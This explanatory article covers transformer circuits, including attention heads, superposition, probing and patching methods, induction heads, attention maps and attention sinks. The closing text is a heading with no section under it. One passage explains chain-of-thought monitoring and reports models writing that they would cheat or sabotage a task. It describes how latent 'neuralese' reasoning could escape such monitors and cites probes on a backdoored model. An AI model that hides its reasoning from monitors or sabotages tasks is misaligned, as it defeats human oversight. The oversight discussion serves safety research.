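# Transformer circuits and computation without words

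## How a transformer computes, and three meanings of "without words"

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as pieces of words, and is most commonly used to predict the next one. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and nearly all of the strongest language models now use it. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure. Training then sets the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, but nobody writes the program that those weights carry out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

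Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that program from the weights and activations, the numbers computed as the network runs. Circuit analysis is the branch that traces which internal parts pass which information to which others. Researchers describe the results in English sentences ("this part copies the name"), but the computation itself is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. It is not obvious in advance how well the sentences fit the arithmetic, and the fit matters most for the computation furthest from language.

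### One prompt, from text to prediction

A competent language model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Tokens are not always whole words. "Ralph" with a space in front can be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". For simplicity, each word in this prompt will count as one token, which makes four positions.

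An embedding matrix, $W_E$, assigns each token a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model or tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. A layer can cancel what an earlier one wrote by adding the negative, but it cannot overwrite it. The final vector at a position is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the attention heads and MLP layers added. This makes the model easier to analyze, because researchers can examine each term of the sum separately.

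At the end, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The final vector at the position of "in" is used to predict the next token, and "Rome" should get the highest probability.

With all its layers removed, a transformer is just $W_U W_E$. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best this model can do is reproduce the statistics of adjacent tokens, such as "Obama" after "Barack". That is not enough for the Colosseum prompt, because thousands of different tokens can follow "in". The useful word is two positions earlier, and in a transformer only the attention heads carry information forward from earlier positions.

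### Inside an attention head

A head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ at each position by three matrices, to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then computes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}},\qquad h_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j .$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. Softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, called the attention pattern. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, and the matrix $W_O$ writes the result into the stream at position $i$. In a language model, $j$ covers only the current position and earlier ones. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the dimension of a key, keeps the scores from growing with that dimension. Elhage and colleagues omit this division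 to shorten their algebra, but Minneker's university lecture *Interpretability* (2026) includes it.

Here is a toy head at the position of "in", reading from only two positions, "Colosseum" and "is". Let the query be (2, 0, 2, 0). Let the key at "Colosseum" be (1, 1, 1, 0) and the key at "is" be (0, 1, 0, 1). The dot products are 4 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}=2$ gives scores of 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Now give "Colosseum" the value (10, 0) and "is" the value (0, 10), where the first number might stand for "Roman landmark" and the second for "verb in the present tense". The weighted sum is (8.8, 1.2). The head has moved mostly landmark information to the position where the model needs it. (Real heads work with vectors of 64 or 128 numbers, and nobody labels the entries.)

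Changing the value at "Colosseum" to (−10, 0) would alter what arrives at "in" but leave the weights at 0.88 and 0.12, while changing a key would alter the weights but not the values. Elhage and colleagues built their analysis on this separation. The query and key matrices affect the match between two positions only through the product $W_Q^T W_K$, which they call the QK circuit and which sets where a head attends. The value and output matrices affect the content that moves only through the product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, which sets what the head copies from there. They also note that if you run an attention-only model once, record all its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns frozen, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, because all the nonlinearity was in the choice of where to attend.

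The split also predicts mistakes. A head that attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" can raise the probability of "mind" (keep in mind) and of "bay" (keep at bay). But the OV circuit's output depends only on the token "keep", so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models. The errors would have been hard to explain from the models' outputs alone.

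An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows the attention heads in each layer and works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, then applies a nonlinear function to each entry, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Another matrix brings the result back to the size of the stream. The entries of the long list are the layer's neurons. In the Colosseum prompt, MLP layers at "Colosseum" may plausibly add information about its city, which a head then carries to "in", but this would need to be tested in a particular model. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers use as a standard test case, has 144 heads, so the information could take many other routes.

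### Features, superposition and circuits

The circuits programme began with InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied in *Zoom In*, an essay from OpenAI. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the claim about different models. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's space of activations, often a single neuron, that tracks some property of the input, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and its incoming weights make it respond more strongly to window features at the top of its field of view and wheel features at the bottom.

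Their evidence for neurons that detect curves was unusually thorough, with seven lines of argument. For example, they checked which photographs activated the neurons, tested them on synthetic curves at many angles, and traced the incoming and outgoing weights. They also built replacement neurons by setting the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the mechanism, and the replacements behaved much like the originals. This was a harder test of their explanation than whether it sounded right.

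In the layer after the car detector, however, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a neuron just for cars. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, meaning that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent three features as arrows pointing away from the origin, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, projecting onto the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negatives to zero recovers exactly 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are both on at strength 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come through at half strength. Superposition therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, such as cars and dogs. It improves quickly as layers get larger, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions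 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Packing several meanings into one neuron makes a network harder to analyze. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another such neuron, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. Much later work tries to separate these meanings. The index of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists a study of superposition in toy models from September 2022 and the use of a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer from October 2023. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction has one meaning.

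Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, extended the programme to transformers in December 2021. They studied models with at most two layers, mostly without MLP layers. They had made little progress with MLPs, and they called the omission a major weakness. Transformers also needed a somewhat different approach from image networks, because attention moves information between positions and the residual stream has no natural axes. One could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave the same, so a single coordinate of the stream need not mean anything. Partly for this reason, many transformer circuits are diagrams of heads, MLP layers and the information passed between them, and they include features only where a method has extracted them.

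### Four ways to test an explanation

The probe is the oldest of the common tools. A researcher collects activations from a layer, labels each with a property of the input, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the result shows little more than this, because the classifier may have computed the property itself. Hewitt and Liang checked for this by training probes on random labels, which a probe can get right only by memorising them. More flexible, nonlinear probes scored well on both the real and the random labels.

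Even when a probe accurately detects information in an activation, it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with that information. A probe could very likely recover from an activation at "Colosseum" that the word is long, or that the prompt is in English, but neither fact need play any part in producing "Rome". Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets in which a property had the same value in every example, so tracking it couldn't help the model, and found that probes could still learn to read the property from the model's activations. A vector that summarises a sentence retains plenty of information about it that later layers may not use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses.

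The logit lens applies the model's own output step early, to the residual stream $h_l$ at layer $l$, and needs no training. The result is $\text{softmax}(W_U h_l)$. For the Colosseum prompt, it shows at which layer "Rome" becomes the top-ranked token. Minneker credits the idea to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist and notes its main defect. Training fitted $W_U$ to the last layer, so readings from early layers can be wrong even when they give a token high probability. The tuned lens, by Belrose and colleagues, learns a correction for each layer. The logit lens can also mislead in studies of computation without words, because it ranks tokens for any vector, including one that holds a running count or an angle and has nothing to do with any token.

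Activation patching changes a model's activations rather than just reading them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts about landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the rest of the network uses it. The experimenter repeats this for every layer. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, but would miss the components that recall facts, since both prompts may use them in the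 same way.

A component can matter even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, concludes too quickly from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere. Suppose some component acts only when A and B both carry the right information. Copying the right activation into A alone, in a run where everything else is wrong, then changes nothing, although A matters. If instead either A or B is enough, corrupting A alone in a good run also changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore separate two experiments. Patching good activations into a bad run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and patching bad activations into a good run tests whether the originals were necessary.

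An effect measured on one component may not hold when another component changes. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove that, for idealised linear connections, patching one site at a time fails to detect 30% of the dimensions of the class of interactions they consider when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five. But in the one published connection they tested directly, a well-known one in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62%.

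Ablation is a blunter method that replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and records what the model can no longer do. The average is somewhat better, since zero has no special meaning as an activation. A failure after ablation shows that the model needed the component, but doesn't show what the component did. It may have dealt with landmarks, place names or English generally. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. When researchers ablate certain important heads in GPT-2, backup heads that normally do little take over part of the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation made up about 70% of the lost effect, which would make an important component look less than a third as important as it was.

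None of these tests is decisive alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a reasonable standard for strong evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the result holds on examples not used to find the circuit.

### Without words, in three senses

In the mildest sense, computation without words is what a text model does between reading words and producing them. Between "in" and "Rome", for example, there were only vectors. These vectors may still correspond closely to words, and how many do is an empirical question. Copying a repeated phrase and adding two numbers are also computation without words in this sense.

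A transformer can also run on data other than language. The tokens may be squares on a chessboard or the amino acids of a protein, and a logit lens would then return squares or amino acids. The analyst has to use terms from chess or biochemistry, or invent new ones. Work on InceptionV1, an image model, suggests that researchers can still study a feature that has no existing name. Olah and colleagues found neurons in it that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. They had not anticipated such a feature, so they named it a "high-low frequency detector" and tested it in the same way as the curve detectors.

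The most consequential sense concerns reasoning that takes many steps. Within one pass through a transformer, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that an ordinary language model gets around this limit by writing a token and reading it back in, so that the early layers can build on it. A long enough calculation must therefore pass through the written chain of thought. This channel is narrow, because one token out of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, while a residual stream vector contains thousands of numbers. Latent reasoning widens the channel by passing on vectors instead of text, as the experimental systems Coconut and CODI do. Such vectors are informally called "neuralese". *What's neuralese and why is everyone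 so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does more of its computation before each written word.

The alarm is about oversight. Developers use automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, and Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models wrote plainly that they were about to cheat or sabotage a task. The written record was never complete, and a model can do harm that takes little reasoning without writing anything incriminating. But when a task is too hard for a single pass, the model has to write out some of its reasoning. Latent reasoning would remove that guarantee. The guarantee can also weaken while models still pass their steps on as text. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better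 base models and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without written steps, and they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their text. Monitors of a latent reasoner would have to work on the vectors themselves, and one early result is encouraging. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ramjee in which probes on the vectors of a deliberately backdoored model detected misaligned reasoning although the output looked fine. However, Ramjee knew what to look for, and a probe needs labelled examples of what it is supposed to find.

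## Induction heads: copying a pattern whatever the tokens mean

The first circuit that researchers worked out in a transformer continues repeated patterns. If the tokens A B occurred earlier in a text and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. It consists of two attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found it in a two-layer model without MLP layers, determined its mechanism from the weights, and named the second head an induction head.

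### Why one layer is not enough

One-layer models copy a lot. In one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. But such a head only attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the statistics of the training text. After "R", for example, it may attend to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". If two tokens A and B never occurred together in training, the head would not have learned to attend to B when the current token is A.

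The obstacle is that the attention score $s_{ij}$ depends only on the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$. In the first layer, the vector at B holds the identity of B and perhaps its position. The head at the second A should attend to B because A came just before B, but the vector at B doesn't yet contain that information. In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer can add it.

Suppose tokens A and B are at positions 5 and 6, and A appears again at position 20. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, so at position 6 it attends to position 5. Its OV circuit adds the identity of A to the residual stream at position 6, in different directions from those that hold the identity of B. The vector at position 6 now represents "B, preceded by A".

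In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 20 from the current token, A. It computes its keys from the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 6 also encodes A and matches the query. The induction head therefore attends from position 20 to position 6. Its OV circuit copies the identity of B from there to position 20, where the unembedding turns it into a higher logit for B.

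With a vocabulary of three tokens, one can do this by hand. Let each vector have six numbers, three marking the token itself and three marking the token before it. For the sequence A B C A, the stream after the first layer is

$$(1,0,0\,|\,0,0,0),\quad (0,1,0\,|\,1,0,0),\quad (0,0,1\,|\,0,1,0),\quad (1,0,0\,|\,0,0,1).$$

Let the query be five times the first half of a vector, and the key be the second half. The query at the final A is (5, 0, 0), and its dot products with the four keys are 0, 5, 0 and 0. Softmax (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$) gives the second position a weight of 0.98 and each of the others less than 0.01. If the value is the first half of the vector, the head writes (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), which is almost entirely B. Swapping the labels of the tokens would not change any of these numbers.

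In a trained model, the part of the score that does this work is

$$s_{ij}\approx t_i^{\top} M\, t_{j-1},\qquad M=W_E^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top}W_K)\,(W_O'W_V')\,W_E .$$

Here $t_i$ is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the primes mark the matrices of the previous-token head. The score for position $j$ depends on the token at $j-1$, a shift that a single layer cannot make.

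If this account is right, $M$ should give high scores when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues checked this using the eigenvalues of $M$. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a group of tokens that match one another, and a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues of $M$ were overwhelmingly positive, as were those of the corresponding matrix for the OV circuit. This is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

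Elhage and colleagues use the term composition for cases where one attention head uses the output of an earlier head. In key composition, which the induction head relies on, the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In query composition it enters the queries, and in value composition the values. Key and query composition change where the later head attends, while value composition changes what information it moves, so that the pair acts like one extra head. For example, two previous-token heads linked by value composition would fetch information from two positions back.

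A different circuit can produce the same behaviour, so watching a model repeat a phrase isn't enough to tell which circuit it uses. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a version in GPT-2 that uses query composition. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position. The induction head's query then moves that position forward by one.

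A software bug initially hid some of the composition between heads in the original two-layer model. The corrected plot showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### A test on random tokens

On ordinary prose, an induction head is hard to distinguish from a head that has learned which words tend to go together. Elhage and colleagues therefore used a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times, where the statistics of English could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current token.

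Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as any head that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. To score the attention property, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measured the share of a head's attention that went to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Such heads are common across models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a score between 0.87 and 0.98 for the best head in each of eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.01.

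An induction head follows a rule that fits in one English sentence: if A was followed by B earlier, predict B when A appears again. The rule depends on a relation between tokens, so it holds even for meaningless sequences. The model's state at B is harder to put into words. The previous-token head writes "preceded by A" in its own directions, so a logit lens applied at B may well not show A. Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism by multiplying weight matrices, without having to translate any vector into a word.

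The one-sentence rule doesn't fully describe trained induction heads. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, reported a replication in which the group replaced the attention patterns of trained heads with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches (and to the first token) recovered only about 65%, and adding matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The rest of the head's behaviour is fuzzier, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) may explain some of it. The paper proves that a two-layer induction circuit can blend long matches with shorter ones, much as older language models smoothed their word counts, though trained models may do something else.

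### A sudden change during training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use what came earlier in its prompt. They proposed this for transformers of any size, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The loss at a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the measure is $L_{50}-L_{500}$, averaged over many texts. The paper studies 34 models, using copies saved during training. Most were small, with one to six layers, and only some of these had MLPs. Six were "full-scale" models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

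In every model with more than one layer, the measure jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. The one-layer models had neither the heads nor the jump.

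The change also made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model after the jump was better at finishing "The Dursleys", which had appeared before. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", as a copying rule would be, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times until then.

Two things happening together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it:

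$$k_j \;\to\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the mixing weight $\sigma(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1. This gives a single layer the shift that normally takes two. One-layer models with the change went through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. So the shift is sufficient to set off the jump in small models, although larger ones might rely on other mechanisms as well.

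The best evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero while keeping all the attention patterns as they were. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, which is good causal evidence. In small models with MLP layers, ablation showed that the heads contribute, but was only suggestive about whether they contribute most of it, since heads and MLP layers can work together. *Reading Without a Reader* later gave a reason to take this seriously. In a model of 70 million parameters, removing the best induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer beside it lowered the score by 2.16. (Taking a whole MLP layer out of a six-layer model presumably breaks plenty of other things too.)

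Ablating every head in the full-scale models would have taken too much compute, so the evidence for those models was correlational. The jump and the heads appeared together, but the timing was coarse because there were only 14 or 15 saved copies of each model. Olsson and colleagues also named a good alternative explanation, that a model might learn to compose heads in general during that window, with induction heads as just one result.

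The researchers did find suggestive examples in their 13-billion-parameter model. One head that passed the random-token test also attended to the right words when translating between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number showed whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct type, compared with roughly a quarter if spread evenly. These few examples make the larger claim plausible, but they can't establish what share of in-context learning the heads account for.

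After the jump, the measure of in-context learning was about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. Large models are far better at picking up a new task from a prompt, so the measure evidently did not capture this difference.

### What drives in-context learning in larger models

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few worked examples of a task and then a new case. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo", which the model cannot copy because it is not in the prompt. Todd et al. and Hendel et al. had separately found another mechanism for such tasks. The outputs of certain heads, averaged over many prompts for one task, form a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any useful examples.

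Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they scrambled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The top 2% of heads by this score hardly overlapped with the top 2% by induction score. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some function-vector heads.

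When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between their effects grew with model size. These results probably explain much of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who had found that removing the top induction heads significantly worsened performance on a range of tasks. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters on the older measure used by Olsson and colleagues, $L_{50}-L_{500}$, which captures a real ability but a different one from few-shot learning.

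Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism of function-vector heads. Induction heads formed at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads only at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, but the researchers saw no function-vector head turn into an induction head.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this kind of dependence by training a billion-parameter model. To discourage induction, they left out the loss at every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching token. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text. After 5,000 steps the model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, against 93.7% for an ordinary model. Leaving out the loss at the same number of randomly chosen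 tokens gave 93.5%, so the drop came from the choice of tokens.

The sudden jump disappeared, yet the model still learned tasks like the one with capitals. Across 34 tasks that required producing an answer without copying it, the new model averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Excluding prompts that happened to contain the right answer among their examples, the new model scored higher, 22.1% to 15.1%. Function-vector heads also formed. The stepping-stone idea now looks weaker, at least in its strong form, although some weak induction heads survived and may have been enough. The scores are also low, and the models were fairly small.

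Suppressing copying, however, does not teach a model to compose an answer. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes a small model that kept copying a nearby phrase when it should have composed a new answer. During further training, a penalty reduced ten copying heads' attention to that phrase almost to zero, but the model still never produced the right answer.

The newest comparison, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), mostly supports Yin and Steinhardt. It compares an ordinary model, one that gained layers during training, and one that reuses its layers. The last two relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, but in all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

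Induction heads remain important for repeating things exactly and in order. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* that removing these heads made models less likely to follow a recalled item with the next one on the list. It also hurt models' ability to recall a list in order more than removing random heads did.

Copying by meaning seems to use different heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that carry a whole word made of several tokens. They patched in a head's output at the position just before the word and measured whether this raised the probability of the word's second token, which the model predicts one position later. These "concept induction heads" attend to the end of the word's earlier occurrence, where its meaning tends to collect, while ordinary induction heads attend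 to the token to be copied next. In Llama-2-7b, removing the concept heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but not the copying of nonsense, and removing the ordinary induction heads did the reverse. The split was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, one of the four models tested. With 32 ordinary induction heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it should have copied word for word. After the same removal, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line instead of copying it.

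## Attention maps and the circuit that picks a name in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues recognised induction heads partly by where they attend on random tokens. Many researchers have interpreted attention on ordinary text more loosely. They draw a head's attention pattern as a grid, or as shading over the words, and treat the darkest words as the reason for the output. Such an attention map shows the weights the head used, but it is less clear whether those weights explain the output.

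### Can attention weights explain an output?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Their network reads a text in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer takes the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, and a final layer turns that into a prediction. For one negative film review, the attention map highlighted "waste", and the network gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. When they moved the attention to "was", the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

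For each text, they also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction, and they often found some that were almost completely different. The original weights agreed only modestly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. But changing the attention did change the prediction in some cases, such as when hospital notes showed that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words revealed the diagnosis.

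The general result probably arises because each $h_t$ already contains information from the rest of the text. If every $h_t$ were the same vector $h$, the weighted average would be $h$ whatever the weights were, since they add up to one. Jain and Wallace found some support for this explanation. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews.

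Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set them separately for each text instead of having the network compute them as it normally does. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second set of weights with the same output shows that the original set is one of several explanations, but not that it is false.

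Their experiments narrowed the disagreement. On two news datasets, a network forced to weight all words equally did almost as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is a perfect score). Learned attention was hardly needed there, so shuffling it proves little. They then trained whole networks that matched the original predictions while attending differently, although the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

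Finally, they handed the frozen weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The learned weights therefore did contain real information about which words matter. (On one medical dataset, however, the adversarial weights worked just as well.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which match what the model computed. They accept that their own adversarial networks should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention. Circuit analysis requires faithful explanations, so it can use an attention map only as a starting point.

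### Rollout and the size of the values

In a transformer the mixing happens again at every layer. By layer 5, the vector at "John" may hold information from most of the sentence, and a head that attends to this position is not simply attending to the word "John". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. If $W_l$ is the attention pattern in layer $l$, averaged over heads, rollout computes

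$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \tilde A_l=A_l\,\tilde A_{l-1},$$

where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. Suppose that in layer 1 token B attends only to A, while C attends only to itself. In layer 2, C attends only to B. The raw map for layer 2 links C to B and shows nothing about A. Rollout gives C half its information from C, a quarter from B and a quarter from A.

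Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural after phrases such as "the key to the cabinets". They measured each word's importance by blanking it out. In the last layer, raw attention correlated with importance at 0.29 and rollout at 0.71. The gain was much smaller in a second model, trained to classify sentiment, where raw attention and rollout both had correlations of around 0.1 with gradients. Rollout is also biased towards early tokens in models like GPT-2, where each position can attend only to what came before it.

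Rollout's even split between attention and the residual stream is a convention, and the method doesn't account for what the head copies. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on one of length 2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the length of each weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$, where $f$ applies the value and output matrices.

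Earlier studies of BERT, a language model that uses context from both directions, had found that its heads attend heavily to commas, full stops and the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors at these tokens are small, and tend to be smallest where the attention weights are largest, so the large weights have little effect. This supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has no information to add. Vector length is an imperfect measure too, since a long vector may point in a direction that no later component uses.

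### Attention sinks

GPT-style models mostly use the first token for the same purpose. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one. A head therefore cannot attend to nothing, and the first token is always available because every later position can attend to it.

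The researchers found the effect while trying to save memory. When Llama-2-13B kept only the last 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

A calculation shows why losing the sink does so much damage. Suppose a head gives the sink a score of 4 and three other tokens a score of 0 each. The sink gets a weight of 0.95 and the others get 0.017 each. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing. Without the sink, the other three get 0.33 each, and the head writes 19 times as much of their content.

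Sinks receive much of the attention in a model. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention, averaged over the layers of a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one layer. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports a share of about 56% from layer 4 to layer 11 of GPT-2 small and explains how the sink arises there. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The first MLP layer turns the vector for position 1 into a few very large numbers, and the resulting keys match a constant that the model adds to every query. Every token therefore attends to position 1, whatever the text is about.

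Erasing the first token's embedding left 99.7% of the sink, but giving that token the second token's position vector left only 3%. Many other architectures lack the constant and still form sinks, so they must use another mechanism.

### Seven kinds of head

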